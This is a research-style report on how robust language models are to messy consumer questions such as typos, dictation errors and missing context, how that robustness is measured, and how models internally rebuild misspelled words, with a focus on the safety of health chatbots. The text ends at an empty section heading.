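# Robustness of language models to messy consumer questions, and what it means for the safety of question-answering products

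## What input noise is and where it enters a question-answering product

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in a passage, and then train it further to respond to questions and instructions. Before the model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words, and turns each token into a number. The model receives only this sequence of numbers and does not process the letters directly.

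A question-answering product is a service that uses a language model to answer the public's questions. Examples include ChatGPT, the AI summary above a page of search results, and the chat window on a pharmacy's website. Besides the model, the product has an interface, usually some kind of search, and safety filters.

Input noise means accidental departures of a question from clean written text, such as typos, slang, dictation errors or odd spacing. Robustness is how correct and consistent the answers stay when the question is noisy. Developers and researchers mostly test models on clean text. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), this often overestimates how well the models do in real use.

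### The path of a question through a product

Suppose a person types this into a health chatbot: "can i take ibuprofin w lisinopril, bp been high". Lisinopril is a common blood pressure medicine, and ibuprofen is a painkiller sold without a prescription. A pharmacist would understand the message at once and be concerned, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of lisinopril, and the two together can strain the kidneys. A good reply would advise holding off on ibuprofen until a pharmacist or doctor agrees, ask how high the readings have been and whether there are other symptoms, and mention that paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is often safer.

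People enter a message by keyboard or by speech recognition, which converts spoken words into text. On a phone, autocorrect may replace an unfamiliar drug name with a familiar word before the person presses send. A speech recogniser may transcribe "lisinopril" as "listen a pill". *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) describes dictation tools that also pass the transcript through a language model, which tidies and reformats it before it is sent. The speaker may never proofread the result.

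Many products then apply query rewriting, which automatically corrects or rewords the question before it reaches the search step or the model. A good rewrite of the example would be "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril if my blood pressure has been high?" A poor one would be "ibuprofen lisinopril interaction", which fixes the spelling but leaves out the high blood pressure.

The product then retrieves documents related to the question for the model to use in its answer. If the search matches words literally, "ibuprofin" will find few official leaflets and perhaps a forum thread with the same misspelling. The correctly spelled "lisinopril" will still bring up general pages about blood-pressure treatment. The model would then receive accurate documents, none of which mentions taking the two drugs together.

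The model's tokenizer splits the misspelled name into less familiar tokens, though a strong current model will nearly always recover "ibuprofen" from them. The end of the message, "bp been high", is harder to interpret. It could explain why the person takes lisinopril, or it could mean that the medicine has stopped working. In African American English, a stressed "been" can also mark a state that began long ago, but typed text does not show stress. The right advice depends partly on whether the person's blood pressure is newly high or has been high for years.

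A safety filter may check the question, the answer or both, and can block a reply, add a warning or display a crisis line. A filter that looks for the phrase "hypertensive crisis", or for a reading such as 190/120, would miss "bp been high". Filters can also trigger in the wrong cases. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported on a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in which the product's suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. OpenAI, which makes the product, responded that the study does not reflect how people typically use it.

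Finally, the answer appears on the screen with "ibuprofen" spelled correctly. The person may take the correct spelling as a sign that the product understood the whole question, including the part that a rewriting step deleted.

A model can often work out what a misspelled word means even when the typo made the earlier search step fail, but it cannot restore a clause that was deleted before the question reached it. An early deletion is therefore worse than an early misspelling, even though the shortened question looks cleaner.

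### Kinds of noise

The table sorts noise by where it comes from, using variations on the same question.

| Source of noise | Example | What a careful reader still has |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of the finger | "can i take ibuprofwn with lisinopril" | The whole question |
| Misspelling | "can i take ibuprofin with lisinopril" | The whole question |
| Missing punctuation | "not taking lisinopril now bp high" | Two possible readings: "now" may belong to either half |
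| Slang or dialect | "pressure been up, ibuprofen cool w lisinopril?" | The whole question, for a reader who knows the usage |
| Dictation error | "can I take ibuprofen with listen a pill" | The whole question, with some effort |
| Emotional or hesitant tone | "sorry, probably silly, but is ibuprofen maybe ok with lisinopril?" | The whole question, with a hint that it is not urgent |
| Missing fact | "can i take ibuprofen" | Too little: the lisinopril is absent |
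| Misleading remark | "my sister says ibuprofen is fine with any pill, how many can i take" | A question that rests on a false belief |

Slips and misspellings look alike on the page but have different causes. Slips depend on the keyboard and the hand. Hu and colleagues model several kinds, including hitting a neighbouring key, swapping or doubling letters, catching an extra key with a wide thumb, and missing the space bar. Many people make the same misspellings because these come from what the writer believes or hears. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) treats phonetic guesses separately from random typos, and also covers the simplified phrasing of people still learning English and the casual register of people who make little effort. One writer may show several of these at once.

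Besides misheard words, spoken questions contain fillers ("um", "like"), false starts and lost sentence breaks. When Hu and colleagues had a language model restate written test questions in a conversational spoken style, the average question grew from about 41 words to 69, with long strings of clauses joined by commas.

Most of the rows in the table show surface noise. These are intent-preserving changes, meaning that a careful reader would still understand the same question. In the last two rows, the user has left something out or got something wrong. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who handle legal problems without a lawyer, makes the same distinction, treating typos separately from variations in substance. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A spelling corrector can turn "ibuprofin" into "ibuprofen", but it cannot supply a medicine that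 the user left out, so the product has to ask.

People often include misleading content in a question without meaning to. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to the public. In one illustrative example, a frightened person has found a small bump under the armpit and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The question is spelled correctly and has a factual answer, but nobody has diagnosed lymphoma, and a doctor would say so before discussing treatment.

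The wording of a question cannot always be separated from its content. Hesitant wording leaves the question intact but suggests that nothing much is wrong. Dictation can also replace one real word with another. If it turns "hypertension" into "hypotension", high blood pressure becomes low blood pressure, and a reader who sees only the transcript cannot detect the error.

Deliberate attacks are a separate subject from accidental noise. An attacker searches for wording that makes a model misbehave, and may try thousands of versions to find it. Sambara and colleagues give "How can I trick my doctor?" as the kind of question that studies of attacks use, and contrast it with the mistakes of well-meaning patients. For attacks, the worst case matters most because an attacker will look for it. For accidental noise, it is more useful to know how common each error is and how much harm it does on average.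 A product can therefore hold up well against attacks and still serve poor spellers badly.

### How often real questions contain noise

The largest counts of misspelling come from search engines. In 2021, Google reported that one in ten search queries contains a misspelling. Microsoft put the figure for Bing at about 15% the same year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing* (2021). Both figures are old and describe search boxes, where people type a few words. Chat messages are usually longer, which gives people more chances to make errors, though autocorrect removes some mistakes.

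There is less direct evidence from chatbots. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and analysed a sample of a few hundred typed queries. They found spelling errors in 9%, and 11% were lists of keywords rather than sentences. The spelling error rate is close to Google's, but it comes from a small group of English-speaking users, recruited in Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States, and a handful of heavy users sent most of the queries. About one question in ten is a reasonable working figure for spelling errors, but it leaves out slang, dictation errors and everything else in the table.

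Missing context was more common than misspelling in the WhatsApp data. About 22% of typed queries needed further information to make sense, such as one asking what a good multivitamin would be "in my case". The previous exchange usually supplied what was missing, but 36% of these queries (roughly 8% of all typed queries) had no relevant earlier conversation.

Health questions seem more likely to leave out necessary information. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and had most of them consult a language model about what to do. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise rate, and the participants were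 acting out scenarios, but a product that answers the first message without asking for more would often lack information it needs.

A question-answering product may get only one message from a user. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. The average user message was 24 tokens long, roughly a sentence or two, and in 55% of the conversations the user sent only one message.

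False assumptions are harder to count. Sambara and colleagues used an automated procedure to screen 33,090 questions and kept 1,103, about 3%, in which the clinician had corrected a misconception instead of simply answering. The procedure discarded cases that depended on images or other comments, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

### How many people ask

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview with OpenAI's head of consumer products. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a second-hand summary of the same interview, adds that 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, including dictation. Practical advice is the largest category of requests, at 28.1%, according to OpenAI data reported in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026).

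OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions in July, up from 230 million in January according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Many of them ask on behalf of someone else, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate of more than 40 million US messages a week about another person's healthcare. Someone describing a parent's symptoms may well not know which medicines the parent takes.

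These are the company's own counts, but surveys also find heavy use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and six in ten read AI summaries in search results, so some people receive AI answers without opening a chatbot. It also found that 20% of adults said they use chatbots for medical advice. ABC News reported a poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found that 29% of respondents use AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. The KFF question was broader, which probably explains much of the difference from Pew's 20%.

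Fewer people ask AI legal and money questions, though the numbers are not small. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 16.3% of people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it. Some told the chatbot that they felt "lost and powerless". Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI. Three-quarters of US adults had sought guidance, so about one in seven had used AI for it.

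### Why noisy questions are a safety matter

A typo that leads to a worse film recommendation is a nuisance, but one that leads to a worse answer about medicines can injure someone. The error is also hard for that person to notice, because they can't compare the answer with the one a cleaner version of their question would have produced.

Bean and colleagues could make that comparison because many participants worked from the same scenario. Two of them sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, and neither could have known about the other's answer. Each conversation happened only once, so we can't tell whether the wording made the difference or the model's answers would have varied anyway. The models were also several generations older than today's.

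Language models write fluent, assured prose whether or not they have understood the question, so the tone of a reply also gives little warning of an error. In the WhatsApp study, Eltigani and colleagues judged about 9% of the chatbot's responses unacceptable, and users let nearly two-thirds of those pass without correcting the chatbot, rephrasing the question or asking for another answer. Most of these failures concerned everyday topics such as news and products, and noise did not necessarily cause them, but the result suggests that users will not catch most of the errors that noise does cause.

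Even rare failures can affect many people at scale. If each of OpenAI's 300 million weekly users asked one health question, one in ten questions contained a misspelling, and one in a thousand of those misspellings made the answer dangerously worse, 30,000 people a week would be affected. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, and the real figure could be far lower for the best current models. A test on a few hundred questions would be unlikely to detect a rate that small.

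Some of these users have other protection. Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey relied on the chatbot alone, and more than half of respondents in a West Health-Gallup survey use AI to supplement their healthcare, before or after seeing a doctor (HealthDay, 2026). However, 14% of recent users in the Gallup survey said they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. These users may have no later appointment at which someone asks about the lisinopril.

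## How robustness to noisy questions is measured

Most studies of input noise use a paired test. The tester takes a question with a known correct answer and makes a noisy copy through a controlled change, called a perturbation. The same model then answers both versions, and the tester scores both replies against the known answer. Because the clean and noisy sets contain the same questions, they are equally difficult apart from the noise. Early test suites such as CheckList (2020) and PromptRobust (2023) compared clean and altered text in this way.

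### Accuracy drops and flips

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 clean questions correctly. On the noisy copies, it gets 50 of those 900 wrong and 30 of the other 100 right, for a total of 880 correct.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − noisy accuracy | 90% − 88% = 2 points |
| Relative drop | accuracy drop ÷ clean accuracy | 2 ÷ 90 = 2.2% |
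| Flip rate | (turned wrong + turned right) ÷ all questions | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% |
| Share of correct answers lost | turned wrong ÷ correct when clean | 50 ÷ 900 = 5.6% |
| Worst-case accuracy | correct in every version ÷ all questions | 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85% |

A safety reviewer needs both the accuracy drop and the flip rate. The accuracy drop measures the net effect of noise, so 30 improvements cancel out 30 of the 50 new errors. But a user who gets bad advice about ibuprofen and lisinopril isn't helped by another user's better answer. The flip rate counts every changed outcome, and the reviewer can then read the 50 newly wrong answers to check whether any are dangerous.

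Rewording questions can change the results on many of them with little change in average accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings.

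Relative drops can mislead when models have different starting scores, because the same loss in points is a larger percentage of a lower score. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, typos in 10% of words lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9% and the largest model's by only 3.7%. The paper interprets this as robustness increasing with size. In points, the losses were nearly equal, at about 2.4 and 2.3, but the smallest model started with a lower score.

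Flip rates also depend on which changes the tester counts. The flip rates in the table are based on changes between right and wrong answers. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, count any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another. When they placed a false health claim before the question, two small models each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but accuracy fell by 6 points for one and 8 for the other.

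### Several wordings of one question

People can misspell or phrase a question in many ways, so some studies test several versions of each. Faghih and colleagues report three kinds of accuracy for such tests. Average accuracy is the share of all replies that are correct, strict accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in every wording, and "any" accuracy is the share it gets right in at least one.

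A model might score 90% on each of three wordings of the same questions. If it fails the same questions every time, its strict accuracy and its "any" accuracy are both 90%. If it fails a different tenth of the questions on each wording, strict accuracy falls to 70% and "any" accuracy rises to 100%. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second the model's success depends much more on how a person phrases the question.

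*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a single score. For each question, let p be the share of wordings that the model gets right. The average of p(1 − p) over all questions measures the variation caused by wording. Dividing it by the total variation, which is average accuracy times one minus average accuracy, gives the share of variation due to wording rather than to some questions being harder than others. In the imaginary example, this share is zero when the model always fails the same questions and about 74% when its failures are spread out. Among the real models tested, it was roughly half for most open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

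"Worst case" can mean strict accuracy, or it can mean the score under the most damaging type of noise. Romanou and colleagues use the second meaning in their main results. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice tests when each test was scored under the word-level change that lowered its score most. These changes included typos, deleted small words, and split or merged words. Typos alone lowered its score by only about 2% on one of those tests, a broad exam of general knowledge, so the 6.5-point drop is not a good estimate of the usual effect of a typo.

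A worst-case figure also depends on how many versions the tester tries, since each extra version is another chance to fail. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested a code-writing model on one to ten altered versions of each task. The measured loss kept growing with the number of versions, and the paper recommends five as a compromise between coverage and cost. Comparing one study's worst of three with another's worst of ten is therefore biased against the second model.

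### Repeating the same clean question

Many studies omit a simple control in which the model gets the same clean question twice. Hu and colleagues ran this control in HIVE, their suite of typing and speech perturbations, and 7.5% of answers flipped between the two runs. A flip rate on noisy questions means little unless it exceeds this baseline.

The flips occurred even though the researchers had turned off random sampling, so that the model always chose its most probable next token. The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A server processes requests in batches, and the order of addition can depend on which requests are in the batch. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that token may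 change too.

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) gives an example from a school maths problem. With the standard settings, the model answered 26 in all three runs. When a feature that should affect only speed was turned on, the first 46% of the reply stayed the same, but then the model added one word and its calculation ended at 13.

With a 7.5% floor, about 75 of the 1,000 outcomes in the illustrative test above would be expected to change on a repeat run, so the 80 observed flips barely exceed the floor. The accuracy drop is stronger evidence of harm, because run-to-run flips tend to go in both directions and largely cancel. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, uses only the questions that flipped and checks whether they split evenly. With 50 turned wrong and 30 turned right, its statistic is (50 − 30)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 5. If flips in both directions were equally likely,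 a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in forty. The noise probably did some harm, but the tester can't tell which of the 50 new errors it caused.

A balanced set of flips can also reflect a real change. Rane tested a setting that stores the model's intermediate results at lower precision to save memory. Compared with one reference run, 63 answers changed from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. But the flip rate was about 3.4%, twice the floor on that system. Comparing the flip rate with the floor reveals a change that McNemar's test would miss.

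Noise floors differ between systems, so a tester can't assume the 7.5% applies elsewhere. In Rane's runs, sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.7% of outcomes. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found a 5.4% flip rate between two identical runs, with no flips for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), reruns changed between 0.7% and 2.7% of results, a much smaller effect than that of rewording the prompt. For one small Llama model, rewording moved scores about 58 times as much as reruns did.

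One repeat run is not enough to estimate the floor. Three restarts of Rane's unchanged system differed from each other on 25 to 62 of 3,380 questions. An automatic check that used the pair with the fewest differences as its floor then rejected the third run as faulty. Rane recommends at least three runs, including some with the requests reordered. Developers who control their own servers can instead use software that keeps the order of arithmetic fixed, which brought the floor to zero in these tests and slowed the model by about 4%. Outside testers of a commercial chatbot usually have to rely on repeat runs.

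The missing control weakens some of the results above. Faghih and colleagues tried to rule out run-to-run variation by switching off random sampling, but the HIVE and Rane results show that this is not enough. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once and acknowledge that the share they attribute to wording is therefore an upper bound. Some of the instability that both studies attribute to wording would probably have appeared even if the wording had not changed.

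### Changed meanings, multiple choice and grading errors

A paired test assumes that the noisy copy is still the same question, but heavy noise can make that false. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, asked people to compare noisy prompts with their originals. The share of prompts that kept their meaning and key information was 88.3% at the lowest of three typo settings, 76.7% at the middle setting and 63.3% at the highest. A model may therefore answer wrongly at the highest setting only because the question had become unanswerable.

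Researchers screen noisy questions for changes in meaning. Hu and colleagues had another model discard rewrites that no longer asked the same thing. This reduced the measured relative loss from 24.1% to 14.9% for the harshest rewrite, which compressed a spoken question into a terse written one. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) screened a French test set of 4,200 questions, each with a lightly and a heavily altered copy. Two models checked every item, human reviewers checked a sample and the doubtful cases, and the researchers replaced four items.

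Researchers also commonly leave numbers unchanged when they add typos to questions, as both of these teams did. This is reasonable because a mistyped number would change the correct answer, but it excludes one of the most dangerous errors in a health question. Someone who types "50 mg" instead of "5 mg" unknowingly asks about a different dose, and accuracy on a paired test doesn't measure whether the product would ask them to confirm the dose.

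Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage because the tester usually garbles the question but leaves the answer options clean. The model then only has to recognise the right drug name or diagnosis, correctly spelled, among the options, whereas users of a health chatbot don't supply any. In HIVE, spoken-style questions lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did on tasks where the model had to work out and write its own answer, but there was no measurable difference on multiple choice.

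With fixed options, however, a tester can track the model's probability for each one and see it move closer to an error even while its accuracy looks stable. In one division problem from Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer after light removal of French accents but switched to a wrong one after heavier removal. The probability of the correct answer had shifted before the switch. Across their six models, heavy noise lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 to 1.8 points, but it also worsened the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

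The grading can also go wrong. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* reports that, at the highest typo rate on a programming test, Claude Opus lost 9% of its accuracy while the smaller Claude Haiku gained 22%. The initial guess was that harder text made Haiku try harder, but its replies got shorter as the typos increased. The gain also disappeared on two other tests.

The grading script caused the rise in Haiku's measured accuracy. Both models often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the script graded only the last. As the typos increased, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, and the script then graded all of its code. When the team counted every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with the number of typos.

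The same kind of fault can exaggerate the harm from changes in wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions around test questions in 12 ways. Under conventional automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation across the 12 versions fell from 28 points to half a point. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artifact of scoring.

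That conclusion fits average accuracy better than it fits individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade replies to 50 questions from each of six tests, and all 12 versions got the same verdict on only 73% of the questions. On the rest, at least one version succeeded and another failed. Better grading removed most of the apparent swings in average accuracy, but results on individual questions still varied a good deal. Some of that variation may again come from run-to-run differences.

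Graders that are themselves language models also make errors. Liu and colleagues found that an automated judge and human reviewers had the same preference in 69 of 96 comparisons. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing such judges, reports a case in which GPT-5.6 Luna changed 2.3% of its verdicts when given the same item again and 6.0% when given a rewording with the same meaning. Testers can reduce these errors by giving the grader the clean question and a reference answer, and by having a person check the flips that would matter most.

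### Where the noise comes from

Testers obtain noisy questions in four main ways, and the choice affects how large the damage looks.

| Source of noise | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes | How much damage a model can absorb | Many errors that people rarely make |
| Keyboard-based typos | The cost of slips of the finger | No misspellings by ear, and usually no autocorrect |
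| Rewriting by another model | The cost of tone, slang or spoken style | The rewriter may drop facts or tidy the language |
| Collected human text | The cost of errors people really made | Often no clean version or known correct answer |

Random noise is easy to generate and to increase in steps. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) altered, doubled or removed letters in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions. Such tests help find the noise level at which a model breaks down, but real questions seldom have half their words misspelled.

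Keyboard-based noise includes only typos that the keyboard layout makes plausible. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, English-speaking judges found 10 of 15 sentences with such typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random typos. Results for Arabic did not differ significantly between the two types. The simulation covers only physical keyboards, a serious gap for products that many people use on a phone.

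The same paper compared random and keyboard-based noise with real typos from Wikipedia, using one Gemma model and four languages. With typos in 40% of words, the model's score on school maths was 26.0 under random noise, 36.2 under the Wikipedia typos and 42.7 under keyboard-based noise. Keyboard-based noise was the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons. Realistic-looking artificial typos may therefore understate how much real typos lower scores, although some errors in the Wikipedia collection go beyond typos and replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

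Rewriting by another model can imitate a chatty tone or a rambling spoken question, which letter changes cannot, but it can also make the question easier. Model-written paraphrases lowered scores only slightly in *Brittlebench*, by about 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have standardised the language. Faghih and colleagues argue that their validated paraphrases give a lower bound on the instability real users would meet. That seems likely for wording, since real questions are messier, but the study lacks a repeat-run control, so it is hard to treat the figure as a firm minimum.

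Collected human text gives the best evidence about which errors people make. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) built the Wikipedia collection by searching the edit history for misspellings that someone had later corrected, then swapped them at random into existing test questions. The questions keep their known correct answers, but the errors come from encyclopedia editors rather than patients and no longer appear in their original context.

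Whole messages from real users avoid that problem, but somebody has to write a clean version of each message, which means guessing what the person meant, and an expert has to decide what a good answer would be. Two careful editors might write different clean questions for "bp been high". Real messages also mix several kinds of noise. Liu and colleagues measure how two kinds interact by adding the separate accuracy drops from typos and from non-native grammar, then subtracting the drop when both occur together. A result near zero means that the drops add up, but the result varied between models and tasks, so separate tests did not reliably predict the combined drop.

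The amount of noise matters as much as its source, and studies count it differently. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* puts the human typo rate at about 3% and finds models mostly robust within that range. Its sample sentences suggest that it counts characters rather than words, because half the words contain an error at 16%. Two of the 24 words are misspelled at 2% and three at 4%, so a 3% rate means roughly one word in ten. That is messier than search queries, most of which contain no misspellings, though the figure may describe typing before people correct themselves. A "10% typo rate" could mean errors in one word in ten if a study counts words, or in a much larger share if it counts characters, and only the first resembles an ordinary careless message.

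## What a misspelling does inside a language model

A misspelled word usually gives the model different tokens from the correct spelling. The model then has to infer the intended word from those tokens and the surrounding text. Researchers have traced part of this process inside small open models and measured how much typing errors reduce accuracy.

### How tokenizers split a misspelled word

A tokenizer works from a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, which its developers compile before they train the model. Most developers use a method called byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters and finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text. It joins that pair into a new piece, counts again, and repeats this many thousands of times. "t" and "h" might join early, and "th" and "e" later. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare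 words stay in several pieces. Raschka's *bpe from scratch* gives the example "This is some text", whose 17 characters become four tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

To split a new question, the tokenizer starts from the question's characters and makes the same joins in the same order. One wrong letter can block a join that the correct spelling allows. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) inserted an "e" into "young", which is normally a single token. The tokenizer split "youneg" into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to youth.

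Tokenizers often split even correctly spelled drug names into pieces. *MedEIR* (2025), which describes a search model for medical text, shows the output of the tokenizer used by Jina, a general-purpose search model. This tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what is left, and so on.

| Spelling | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
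| ibuprofen | ib + up + ro + fen | Printed tokenizer output |
| ibuprofin | ib + up + ro + fin | Expected from the longest-match rule |

If the vocabulary doesn't include the piece "fin", the ending would split further, but the first three tokens should stay the same. The medical tokenizer in *MedEIR* keeps "ibuprofen" whole. That works well for clean text, but "ibuprofin" would then share no token with the correct spelling.

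Casual spelling has a similar effect. UNC Charlotte's *TokenizationExamples* (2026) runs "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!" through GPT-4's tokenizer, which turns the seven words and exclamation mark into 13 tokens, four of them for "rrrracing". According to *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025), a tokenizer might split "doin" into "do" and "in", so a model may need to learn to put such spellings back together.

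An odd answer can have causes other than the way the tokenizer split a word. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives an example in which the small model Phi-3.5-mini was asked what follows from the sentence that ostriches put their heads into the sand to avoid the wind. It answered no for the conclusion that they "bury" their heads in the sand, but yes for the conclusion that they "hide" them there. The tokenizer had split "bury" into "b" and "ury". But to bury something means to cover it completely, so the difference in meaning could explain the answers equally well.

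### How a model rebuilds the word

The model turns each token into a list of numbers. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's numbers separately.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked for where a language model combines pieces into a word. They split common English words that are normally a single token, then compared the model's internal numbers for the split and intact versions. Llama 2-7B rebuilt "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilt "error" badly from "err" and "or". When they copied the output of the second layer's attention from the "poor" run into the "error" run, later layers represented something much closer to "poor". Across 6,409 such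 pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful rebuild.

Attention in this layer passes on a weak signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, although some models spread them over as many as ten layers. The model's predictions also depend on where the word is split. It made nearly the same predictions from "ad" and "vanced" as from "advanced". But when the split was "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word like "draft" or "diet".

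Those words were all spelled correctly. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on misspelled words, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or adding one. They checked which vocabulary word was closest to the model's internal representation at each layer. In Llama 2-7B, the closest word was the intended one for about 40% of misspellings at the best layer, roughly halfway through the model. The figure was more than 80% for correctly spelled words that had been artificially split into pieces. If a match at any layer counts, the figures rise to 66% and 93%.

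The model may have understood some of the remaining misspellings, since it might use a word's meaning without producing a close match on this measure. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that a wrong letter does more harm than an unusual split alone.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the words they rebuild. The researchers gave three models questions split into single letters with no word boundaries. Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 to 7.8 points of accuracy across four tests, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. The researchers then erased the part of the internal representation that corresponded to each rebuilt word. Accuracy fell sharply when they began erasing in the early layers and hardly changed when they began later. The models therefore needed the rebuilt words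 in the early layers, before the later layers worked out an answer.

The share of words a model recovers doesn't explain why some models cope better than others. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 51% to 55% of words by this measure and lost 2 to 9 points, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% and lost over 30 points. Yang and colleagues found no single design feature that explained such differences between model families.

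#### Context and "typo neurons"

A word's pieces don't always identify it, so the model must also use the rest of the sentence. Tsuji and colleagues studied this by giving models definitions such as "a young swan" and asking for the word, in this case "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word. They looked for neurons (individual values inside the feed-forward networks) that were more active for the misspelled definitions than for either the clean definitions or clean definitions split into an equal number of pieces. Many of these neurons were in the middle layers, which combine information from across a sentence.

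The team then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos.

| Model | Clean | One typo | Clean, neurons off | One typo, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 95% | 96% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most 3 points, so the selected neurons are important, but the name "typo neurons" overstates how specialized they are. In the two smaller models, switching them off hurt accuracy on clean definitions more than on misspelled ones, and in the largest it hurt both equally. They probably process words and grammar in general and become more active when a word is misspelled. Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

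Some of the tolerance comes from training models to follow instructions. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng et al., 2025) found that when correctly spelled text is split into tokens in an unusual way, models treat it as if it contained misspellings. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, imitates the apparent mistakes and drifts into nonsense, while a model trained to follow instructions keeps writing fluently.

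#### Rare words and drug names

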